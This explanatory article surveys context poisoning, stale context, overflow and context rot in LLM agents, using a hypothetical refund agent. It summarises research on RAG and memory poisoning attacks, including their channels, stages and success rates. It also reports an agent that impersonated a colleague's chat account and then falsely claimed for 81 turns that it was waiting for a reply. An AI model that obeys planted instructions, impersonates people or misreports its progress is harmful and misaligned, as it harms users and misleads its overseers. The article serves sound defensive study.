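# Poisoned, stale and overflowing context in LLM applications, and how operators detect it

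## What goes into a model's context and how it can fail

A large language model (LLM) generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and on its context, which is all the text it receives for one response. In a business application, the user types only a small part of that text. Software assembles the rest from instructions, earlier messages, company documents, stored notes and the output of other programs. If the assembled text contains a falsehood, a rule that has lapsed, or more material than the model can hold or use, the answer can be wrong even when the model works as its developer intended.

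*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one production system, documents four incidents in which the system's agent fabricated information. In all four, the model continued fluently from its context, as it was trained to do, but the surrounding software had supplied bad text: error logs that had leaked into a cache, old alert messages left in the chat history, and summaries from earlier days with no label of their origin. Four incidents from one system cannot show how common the problem is, but they are reason enough to check the context before looking for a fault in the model.

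### Tokens and the context window

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, everything in a request counts toward that maximum, including the instructions, every message, images, documents, tool definitions and tool results. The answer the model is generating also counts, as does any reasoning it writes out first. OpenAI counts input, output and reasoning tokens in the same way.

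Current Claude models can hold up to a million tokens of context. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for general users, puts this at about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Users don't type that much into a support chat, but the window can still fill because the conversation accumulates from turn to turn and the software adds a good deal of its own material.

### How an application builds the context

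The software around a model, which engineers call the harness, assembles the context, runs the tools and manages the history. The model keeps nothing between calls. If a customer gives a name in one message and asks a question in the next, the second response can use the name only if the harness supplies the first message again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that developers normally send the full conversation with every request, and OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the history on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input, because the model still receives them.

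The conversation history can also be inaccurate. Anthropic notes that earlier assistant turns may have been written by a developer rather than by Claude. The model continues from the history it receives in either case.

Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, uses the term "context assembly" for the process that determines what enters the context, in what order, with what priority and under what trust boundary. Some of the material is fixed. For example, the operator (the business that runs the application) sends system instructions with every call to set out the model's role and rules. Most of the other material changes from one request to the next.

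Documents often reach the context through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means searching a collection for passages relevant to the request and placing them in the context. In the common version, software first cuts each document into passages, or chunks. A separate embedding model converts every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a request arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector q, and the software compares q with each chunk's vector d by cosine similarity:

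cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A value near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The software ranks the chunks by this score and puts the top k, perhaps five or ten, into the context. *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from the retrieval company Chroma, used the same method to check its test material. The team cut essays into chunks of one to three sentences, stored their vectors in a database, retrieved the ten chunks closest to a question and read them to make sure that none already answered it.

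Someone had to read the retrieved chunks because the score measures only how closely a chunk resembles the question. A chunk can closely resemble a question without answering it, and two editions of the same policy page will get almost the same score regardless of which is in force. Bousetouane warns that retrieved documents can be stale, irrelevant, incomplete, adversarial or badly ranked.

Some applications load documents on demand instead. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a "just in time" approach in which the context holds only file paths, stored queries or links, and the model uses a tool to fetch the full text when the task requires it.

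A memory store holds records that an application keeps between sessions. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes a note. On Thursday, in a new conversation, the software inserts the note before the user's first message. MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the store as a database specific to each user, which ordinary conversation can change. A single mistaken or hostile sentence saved there can come back in every later session.

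Tools also add text to the context. Vishnyakova (2026), in *Context Engineering*, stresses that a model does not carry out actions itself. It generates a structured description of a call, which gives the name of a function and the values to pass to it. Outside software then runs the function and adds the result to the context. In Vishnyakova's example, a verbose response from a banking system stays in the context through all the later steps of a task, whether or not it is relevant to them.

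When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter version. In the form Anthropic describes, the application holds back the user's latest message, has the model summarise the conversation so far, replaces the history with the summary and then sends the message.

### The refund agent

Anthropic defines an agent as an LLM that uses tools in a loop. For example, a retailer might use a support agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that the kettle from order 48213 does not work and asks for the money back. The harness sends the model the system instructions, the definitions of three tools (order lookup, document search and refund payment), a stored note that the customer prefers email, and the customer's message. The model outputs a request to look up order 48213. The harness runs the lookup, appends the result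 and calls the model again. On the second call, the model outputs a request for a policy search, and the harness appends the five best-matching passages. On the third, it outputs a request to pay the refund, and on the fourth, a message to the customer. The context for the fourth call contains every earlier step.

This process can go wrong in at least five ways:

- The wrong order number: the customer writes 48213, but the agent's first reply has 48231. The reply joins the history, and the later lookup and the refund both use 48231.
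- The planted contact: an outsider posts a product review stating that customers must claim large refunds from a certain email address. The document search covers reviews, returns this one, and the agent sends customers to the address.
- The old policy: in September the retailer cut its return period from 60 days to 30, but the old page stayed in the collection. The search returns it, and the agent approves a refund on day 45.
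- The buried policy: the harness loads hundreds of similar policy records for different products and countries. The right one is among them and everything fits in the window, but the agent applies a neighbouring record.
- The lost approval rule: early in a long conversation, a search returns a page that requires a manager to approve refunds above $500. The harness later compacts the history. The summary covers the order and the complaint but omits the rule, and the agent pays out $800.

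### Four definitions

*Context poisoning* occurs when a false or harmful item enters the context and shapes later output. It is adversarial if someone planted the item and accidental otherwise. *Stale context* was correct when written but no longer applies when used. *Context overflow* occurs when the material exceeds the context window, so the system rejects, cuts or summarises some of it. *Context rot* occurs when a model uses its context less well as the context grows, even within the window.

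| Case | State of the decisive item | Does all the material fit? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order number | Never true; the agent wrote it | Yes | Accidental poisoning |
| Planted contact | Never true; an outsider wrote it | Yes | Adversarial poisoning |
| Old policy | True until September | Yes | Stale context |
| Buried policy | True and present, but unused | Yes | Context rot |
| Lost approval rule | True, but missing from the summary | No | Context overflow |

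A false item in the context counts as poisoning only if it has an effect. If the agent had written 48231 once but then taken the number from the customer's message, the mistake would have been harmless clutter.

The old policy is also false when the agent uses it, and it differs from poisoning only in that it was once true. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a check of dates or versions can catch the old page but will pass one that was wrong from the start. Both kinds of error occur in context files, the text files in which software teams describe a project to a coding agent. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) examined the history of such files and found that rules about dependencies (the outside packages that code relies on) were often wrong when written. Among erroneous claims about file paths, slightly more had been wrong from the start than had gone stale.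 Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, counted a reference in such files as stale only if the code element it names existed when the team first committed the file and had since disappeared. Their procedure discards any name that is absent at both dates, so it cannot detect a claim that was false all along.

Another group of broken rules in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, neither outdated nor simply mistaken, appeared to describe the design a team was moving toward, usually with no note that it was not yet in place. A retailer would make the same error by publishing next month's refund terms with no start date. The terms will eventually be correct, but an agent that applies them today pays the wrong refund. Under the definitions above, this is accidental poisoning.

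Operators can establish context rot only by comparing how the agent handles the same record in a short context and a long one. If the agent misapplies the kettle policy even when that policy is the only record in its context, length is not the cause. If it succeeds there but fails when the context holds four hundred records, the cause is either the length or the other records. Chroma uses the word "distractor" only for text that is on the same topic as the needed evidence but does not answer the question, which describes the neighbouring policies. If the search had never returned the right policy, the fault would be a retrieval miss, which none of the four terms covers.

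Everything in the summary is correct, but the refund is still wrong because the summary omits the approval rule. A summary stating that refunds need no approval would be worse, because overflow would then have caused poisoning and the operator would have two faults to fix. The rule was lost partly because it was in the conversation history, which compaction replaces. If it had been in the system instructions, it would have been sent again with the next call.

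### Disputes over the names

Writers do not agree on what these terms mean. In *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (June 2025), the technology writer Drew Breunig defined context poisoning as a hallucination (a false statement that a model generates) or other error that gets into the context and that later steps refer to repeatedly. The wrong order number fits this definition exactly. In *The State of Context Engineering* (October 2026), Breunig applies the term more broadly to anything in the context that should not be there, including a bad fact from elsewhere.

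Security bodies define context poisoning as something an attacker does. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes an adversary who manipulates the context to change an agent's behaviour persistently, through its memory or through earlier messages in a thread. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, also emphasises persistence. By contrast, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a study of attacks on Google's Gemini assistant, describes "short-term context poisoning" that lasts for a single session and starts from instructions in the title of a calendar invitation.

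In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) define context poisoning in a way that requires neither an attacker nor false information. They measure a model's accuracy A on questions with a short context of length N₀, then add irrelevant text that leaves the right answer unchanged and measure accuracy again at length N. The loss is P(N) = A(N₀) − A(N), and poisoning occurs wherever this loss is positive and more than negligible. The buried policy fits this definition, but the planted contact does not. Using a theorem about a simplified model of attention, they attribute the loss to interference from distractors.

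Here, context poisoning means that the context contains a false or harmful item, regardless of who put it there or how long it lasts. This definition covers both Breunig's sense, labelled accidental, and the security bodies' sense, labelled adversarial. The effect that Ghaffari and colleagues measure is classed here as context rot because it needs a different repair. An operator can treat poisoning by finding and removing the bad item, but the buried policy example has no bad item to remove.

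"Context rot" has been used just as inconsistently. The developer Simon Willison (2025) traced the phrase to a comment on the forum Hacker News that used it for the fall in output quality as a context grows, but also complained that models "poison their own context". Later, in *How to Fix Your Context*, Willison used the phrase to cover poisoning and Breunig's three other categories, and Vishnyakova does the same. Treude and Baltes apply it to project files that have gone stale, while acknowledging that it mainly refers to degradation within the context window. Chroma and Anthropic use it for that degradation, as do the definitions above. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses another term, "context pollution", for models relying too heavily on their own past replies.

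Breunig's three other categories recur often enough in the literature to need a line each:

- Context distraction: the context grows so long that the model over-relies on it and neglects what it learned in training.
- Context confusion: superfluous material in the context leads to a low-quality response.
- Context clash: new information or tools conflict with something already in the context, as when the refund agent's search returns the 60-day page and the 30-day page together.

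## Errors the model writes into its own context

In the refund example, the agent miscopied order 48213 as 48231 and refunded the wrong order. The error spread because the harness feeds a model's output back to it as input:

1. The model generates a false statement, such as a wrong number, a guess about a missing detail or a report of a check that it never ran.
2. The harness stores the statement in the history, or the model copies it into a plan, a list of goals or a summary.
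3. The next call includes the statement. The history may label it as the model's own message, but nothing separates what the model had verified from what it had guessed.
4. The model generates a step that depends on the statement, and the result joins the context too. If another customer happens to have an order 48231, the lookup succeeds and seems to confirm the number.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

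### The Pokémon agent

Breunig's favourite example of context poisoning comes from *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the Game Boy game *Pokémon Blue* through a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. The harness kept the agent's actions in the context, replaced them with a summary every 100 turns and maintained a list of goals.

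In *Pokémon Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in *Pokémon Blue*. The agent spent "many, many hours" looking for the Tea or trying to hand it over. According to the report, the worst cases of this kind arose when false information had entered several parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, and undoing it could take a very long time.

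The harness already used a second instance of Gemini to check the same context for hallucinations every 25 turns. The report names this critic as one source of the agent's fixations.

This single anecdote shows that the failure is possible and that a critic reading the same context may not prevent it, but not how often the failure happens. Nor does it prove that the error persisted because of the context, since the model had probably learned about the Tea in training and might have produced the same goal from an empty context. Testing this would require deleting the false entries and rerunning the agent from the same point. In the second run, the prompt instead told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew of the game. The agent avoided several such hallucinations in that run, but according to the report, the instruction may also have deprived it of some useful knowledge.

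### Three explanations for failure in long runs

A long run can fail without any loop. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one error ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. At 99% reliability per step, 100 steps succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the length H at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

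H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, H is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 steps at 99.9%.

Another possible explanation is that past errors in the context make new errors more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Or the model may guess a missing detail early and keep building on that guess after the user has supplied the correct detail.

Counting flawless runs cannot reveal self-conditioning, where a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. If the error rate is 1% per step until the first mistake and 10% afterwards, the chance of a flawless 100-step run is 37%, the same as with a constant 1% rate, because the rate changes only after the run has failed. But the expected number of errors rises from 1 to about 4.3. An experimenter therefore has to score each step separately and edit the history.

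| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Independent errors compound | The error rate per step is the same whether the history is correct or full of errors |
| Past errors cause new ones | With length held fixed, the error rate rises with the share of errors in the history |
| The model commits to an early guess | Performance recovers if the whole request comes at once or someone removes the guess; other past errors matter little |

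Some researchers have tried to use curves of success against task length to infer whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord and others later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves cannot show this. Tasks differ in difficulty, and the agent fails the hard ones early, so the average risk can appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task.

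*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Across 23,392 runs of ten models, success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones. The decline was mostly faster than independent errors would predict, and the paper infers that agents persist in their mistakes. But longer tasks may be harder at each step, and success on the very long tasks was no lower, at 52.1%. Zhao concludes that experiments need to measure performance on the same task at several lengths.

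### Experiments with errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The team scored whether each update was correct given the previous total, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make the new answer wrong. They then replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors.

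Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with an error-free history, which is an effect of length, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean history but still got worse as errors increased. For these models and this task, independent compounding of errors therefore cannot fully explain the decline.

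Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning offers less protection when the context contains a full failed attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed one or two incorrect solutions in the context of 11 reasoning models and told them to verify each one before solving the problem. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one incorrect solution cut the accuracy of OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 19%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94% to 90%. With so few problems, the smaller drops are uncertain, and on another competition's problems GPT-5 did slightly better with the incorrect solution in its context.

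Labelling the draft as incorrect did not solve the problem. In an arithmetic puzzle whose solutions could be compared by structure, new attempts were closer to the wrong draft than attempts made without it. The drafts came from a few open models, so a model doesn't need to have written an error itself to be affected. *Pigeonholing* (2026) used randomly selected multiple-choice answers as the planted mistakes. Models often repeated them, did so more as the number of mistaken turns grew, and became more confident.

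In tests of small coding models, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that a model's own failed program in the context lowered scores by 6.1 percentage points. Solved examples from other tasks did not lower scores, so the extra text alone does not seem to be the cause.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied models' early guesses. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including code, database queries and arithmetic. In a problem about making snowballs, for instance, the hourly rate, the target and the rate of melting became separate pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The 15 models tested also received each original instruction whole and, in a third condition, all the pieces in one message.

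When the pieces came one at a time, performance fell by an average of 39% relative to the whole instruction. When they came together, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording did little harm. (Breunig gives OpenAI's o3 as dropping from a score of 98.1 to 64.1. Those figures are percentages of o3's own result on whole instructions, for the pieces together and one at a time.)

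Most of the loss was in consistency. The 90th-percentile score, a measure of a model's best runs, fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models often gave a complete answer before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on that answer. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the others.

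Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, rather than to a loss of capability. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that in RAG applications, splitting a question also changes which passages the search returns, so accuracy can fall before the model has made a mistake of its own.

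Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment on five models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when the request came in pieces, by between 0.137 (Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B) on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure how much the models' own replies contributed, the team replayed the same user messages with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged". Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, compared with an average loss of about 0.19 from splitting the request. But the effect varied widely by task, and scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that call software functions and fell by 0.133 on code. In a subset of 264 conversations, padding the neutral replies to the length of the originals made almost no difference, so the gain in that subset did not come from a shorter history.

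The team also took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, and in two thirds of those conversations, several different replacements did. The position of the replaced reply mattered only weakly, whereas the effect should be concentrated near the start if one early guess explained everything. Some of the improvements may be luck. When the team ran 60 of the largest effects three times each, only 43 came out the same way every time.

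### Breaking the loop

Laban and colleagues tested restarting with a consolidated request. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the request one piece at a time. Adding a final message that restated all the pieces raised the score to 76.6. The same list at the start of a fresh conversation scored 90.9, so leaving out the old conversation added another 14 points. In practice, there is no way to know which message will be the last. Software can restate everything so far at each turn, but this scored only 65.3.

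The harness has to build the consolidated request from the user's messages. If it uses the agent's replies, it will copy 48231 into the new conversation.

Removing past replies altogether is a less selective remedy. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, Li and colleagues' neutral replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes but made 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail. Removal may do less harm in everyday conversations, where *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* found that keeping only the latest exchange, or one-sentence summaries of earlier replies, often preserved quality with about an eighth of the context.

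Cheng and colleagues tried a more selective method, in which the model first filtered a failed draft to keep only the useful steps. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47% with no draft, 17% with a wrong draft and 44% when the wrong draft was filtered. Recovery was less complete in other settings, and the method at least doubles the computation. Small coding models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did better when they discarded a failed program and sampled again than when they repaired it, but this advantage disappeared at 7 billion parameters.

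Deleting a failed attempt from an agent's context does not undo its effects on the outside world. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. The refund agent's harness should therefore keep a record of completed refunds even when it deletes the reasoning that led to them.

The remaining option is to check a claim before it enters a plan. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, asking Gemma 3 models to recheck their own work helped at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

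Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed agent runs. In the runs where they could measure it, which were the great majority, the original fault typically appeared about 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief.

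The annotators judged that an independent checker that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. In 20 runs, the most direct safeguard was provenance, a record of where each stored claim came from. These figures are estimates, because nobody reran the agents with the checks in place to measure how many failures they prevented. A provenance rule would be easy to build for the refund agent. The harness would accept an order number into the plan only if it appears in the customer's own message or order records.

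## Documents and memories planted by an adversary

The outsider in the refund example only needed to be able to post a product review, not to have access to the retailer's systems. An adversary's reach depends on which of the harness's sources they can write to. A stranger may be able to publish a page that ends up in a searchable collection, or send an email that an assistant opens. Another customer may share a memory store with the victim.

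### Planted documents

A planted document has to meet two conditions. The search must return it for the question the attacker is targeting, and the model must change its answer after reading it. The chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes | retrieved)

A planted page affects the answer only if it reaches the context and makes a claim the model can use. A page that closely resembles the question will reach the context, but a convincing false refund policy may never do so if it shares no vocabulary with the customer's question.

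According to *RevPRAG* (2024), a study of how to detect planted texts, Zhong and colleagues worked on retrieval in 2023 by altering texts to resemble a set of expected queries. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) was the first study of the whole problem, in which the attacker chooses both a question and the answer the model should give. Its attack succeeded 90% of the time with five planted texts per question in a collection of millions.

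A large collection gives little protection against planted texts. A retailer may have a million pages but only three about returning kettles, and a planted text mainly has to outrank those three. If the harness takes the five best matches, five planted texts can also crowd out every genuine passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question, and the attack still changed answers on several datasets and outperformed earlier methods. An attacker therefore does not seem to need a majority of the retrieved passages.

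Both studies predate the current models, so the attack success rates they report may no longer hold. Newer evidence comes from attacks on memory stores, where software also often selects records by similarity. These attacks require an extra step, because someone or something has to write the record to the store.

### How a false memory gets in

An attack through memory has four stages:

1. The agent reads untrusted content during an ordinary task, such as answering a question about a web page.
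2. The agent, or separate memory software, writes a record that contains the attacker's claim or rule.
3. The session ends and the original content leaves the context, while the record lies unused in the store.
4. A later request retrieves the record, and the agent acts on it.

In an example from *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), a user asks an agent about an outside source, and the agent stores a rule hidden in it. When the user later asks for a new calendar event, the agent follows the rule and adds the attacker's account as an attendee. An ordinary prompt injection typically stops working when the conversation ends. An agent may act on a poisoned memory weeks later, "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with", according to the security specialist David Kasabji, quoted in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026).

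Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory:

- Explicit instruction: the agent finds an instruction to save something and obeys it.
- Standing policy: the system instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and the agent decides what qualifies.
- Compaction: part of the summary of a long session goes into the store.
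- Experience turned into procedure: the agent saves the steps of a completed task as a routine for later use.

In the last three channels, the model chooses what to keep, so an attacker can succeed without any visible command if the false content looks worth keeping.

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases in six classes of attack. They ran it on two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In their paper, "attack success" means only that the agent wrote the planted record to memory. They separately report the share of written records that affected a later session.

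| What the attacker gets into memory | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: then used | Hermes: written | Hermes: then used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A note that the content openly asks the agent to save | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A note that the agent saves after a routine reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim that compaction carries into memory | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
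| A false fact that looks like useful knowledge | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| A false account of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A harmful step in a saved procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives an attack about a 5% chance of succeeding from start to finish against OpenClaw and a 43% chance against Hermes. Since both agents ran the same model, the difference must come from the software around it. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save and puts its stored memory into the system instructions at the start of every session, which makes it better at remembering its user but also easier to poison. OpenClaw's agent sees a memory only if it searches for one.

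For email, web browsing and the messaging service Slack, the benchmark's team gave the agent the hostile text directly, in a block labelled as untrusted external data, instead of having the agent fetch it. This helps the attacker because the text is certain to reach the agent, but the label makes the test harder for the attacker than many real deployments would be.

### Attacks by strangers

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) study what they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls part of a document, web page or code repository that the user shows to an assistant, but cannot see the memory store and takes no part in later conversations. The team tested 700 combinations of a document and a false memory on six models released in 2026.

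When the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about preferences, beliefs and style, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For memories meant to change how an agent uses its tools, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Claude. Claude more often openly refused to store such memories. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the harness presented documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's software does.

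The team then stored false memories alongside genuine ones and opened a new session. A memory manager (a separate model that selects records) retrieved the false memory 90% to 98% of the time when the user's request was on a related topic, and 3% to 18% of the time when it was unrelated.

In *Hidden in Memory*, once a false memory was in the context of a related task, agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The paper's conference abstract applies this range to all successful injections, but the experiment counted only sessions in which the memory had reached the context. With all the stages combined, related requests produced the attacker's intended result in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversations and 3.0% to 66.0% of agent tasks.

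Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory 24 times, and Kimi stored it 22 times. The team chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these counts show that the problem also occurs in real products but do not measure how often a new attack would succeed.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who knows the user's address, can send only one email and gets no feedback. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user a reply that didn't reveal it, and behaved differently in a later session. The researchers trained a small language model, MemGhost, to write the emails.

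In 56 test cases, MemGhost succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 when the agent checked the inbox on its own schedule, and 75.0% when the user asked for the check. Against an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit, the rates were 71.4% for scheduled checks and 48.2% for requested ones. Five simpler attacks that the team wrote by hand never succeeded against either model. The high rates therefore apply to a capable attacker who has rehearsed on a copy of a similar agent.

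The test conditions also favoured that attacker. Every test began with a clean workspace and the email already in the inbox, so no spam filter could stop it. The study did not follow a memory through weeks of normal use, when an agent might revise or bury it.

### Attacks by other users

Some applications share memories between users, so that a solution found for one user can help the next. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025) showed that an ordinary user can poison these shared memories just by sending requests. The attack, MINJA, leads the agent to store records that associate one item with another. When another user later asks about one patient, for example, the agent looks up a different patient.

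Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents that handled health records, shopping and general questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the intended record, and 76.8% of the victims' requests then went wrong. This failure rate ranged from 57.0% on one set of health records to 98.9% for the GPT-4o shopping agent. The shopping agent was supposed to store only exchanges that had satisfied the user, but this did not prevent the attack because attackers judge their own exchanges.

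The memory stores in these tests were nearly empty at the start. The health agent had four records and the others had none, although the team mixed 30 to 50 unrelated requests in with the attack. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a health-record agent, first with an empty store and then with six correct records, two of which concerned the targeted patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to about 7% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 53% to zero with the small open model Llama-3.1-8B.

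The genuine records helped because they resembled the victim's question more closely than the planted ones did, so they were retrieved into the context first. This protection weakened as the harness retrieved more records. The attack's success rate against GPT-4o-mini was 6% with three retrieved records, 20% with five and 38% with ten. The last setting was extreme because the store held only ten records, six genuine and four planted, so the harness retrieved all of them.

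Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues infer that the attack would be very hard in a hospital with millions of records. Their evidence is thin because the experiment used one pair of patients and one question. Records about other patients may also offer little protection, for the same reason that a large document collection offers little. In an earlier experiment, Dong and colleagues increased the number of unrelated requests from 25 to 100. The attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of health records but stayed above 80% on another.

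### Existing memories and newer models

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test on a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The attacker adds text to a single tool result, and the agent then continues with ordinary tasks over a series of sessions. The study compares five open-source memory systems by counting how many of the later tasks the planted text affected.

When all the tasks came from one area, such as banking or travel, a simple planted text affected 7.8% to 21.0% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. After a second model revised the text for each system, the range was 9.3% to 46.3%. Much of the variation arose between storing the text and using it. Graphiti, which stores facts as a network of relations, almost always kept some version of the planted text but returned it in only about a third of later tasks. In one inspected run, the store held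 the exact text, but the search returned only relations between entities, which did not include the instruction.

In another test, with tasks from several areas, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. Retrieval and harm fell in all five systems. The planted text affected no later tasks in Letta and at most 5.3% in the other four. But a low rate per task can still add up over long use. In Memora, which had the 5.3% rate, the attack succeeded at least once in 45.2% of the runs.

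In four of the systems, a planted record's effect faded as more sessions passed. Without the added history, Letta still showed the effect in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because it includes a core part of its memory in every session. The planted content also spread in all five systems. An agent that acts on a false record may save an account of what it did, creating another false record. An operator who deletes only the original can leave the later ones behind.

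The studies differ so much in their assumptions that a direct comparison of their success rates would be misleading.

| Study | What the attacker can write | What memory already holds | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Requests to an agent with a shared store | Zero or four records, then unrelated requests | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues | Requests to an agent with a shared store | Zero or six records | GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B |
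| Dash and colleagues | Web pages, emails, files and tool results | The agents' default set-up | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Part of a document that the user supplies | Genuine memories, in the retrieval tests | Six models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | One email, already in the inbox | A clean workspace | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four others |
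| Yang and colleagues | Text in one tool result | Nothing, or about 50 sessions | GPT-5.6 Luna; three others in some tests |

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The best field evidence concerns advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to plant promotional text in assistants' memories. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and all were real businesses rather than criminal groups. The companies put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

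Microsoft suggests that the technique is "already widespread", and free tools let any website add such a button. But the count covers only attempts, and Microsoft gives no figure for how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the text. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied by assistant and changed over time, and it could no longer reproduce several reported behaviours in its own Copilot.

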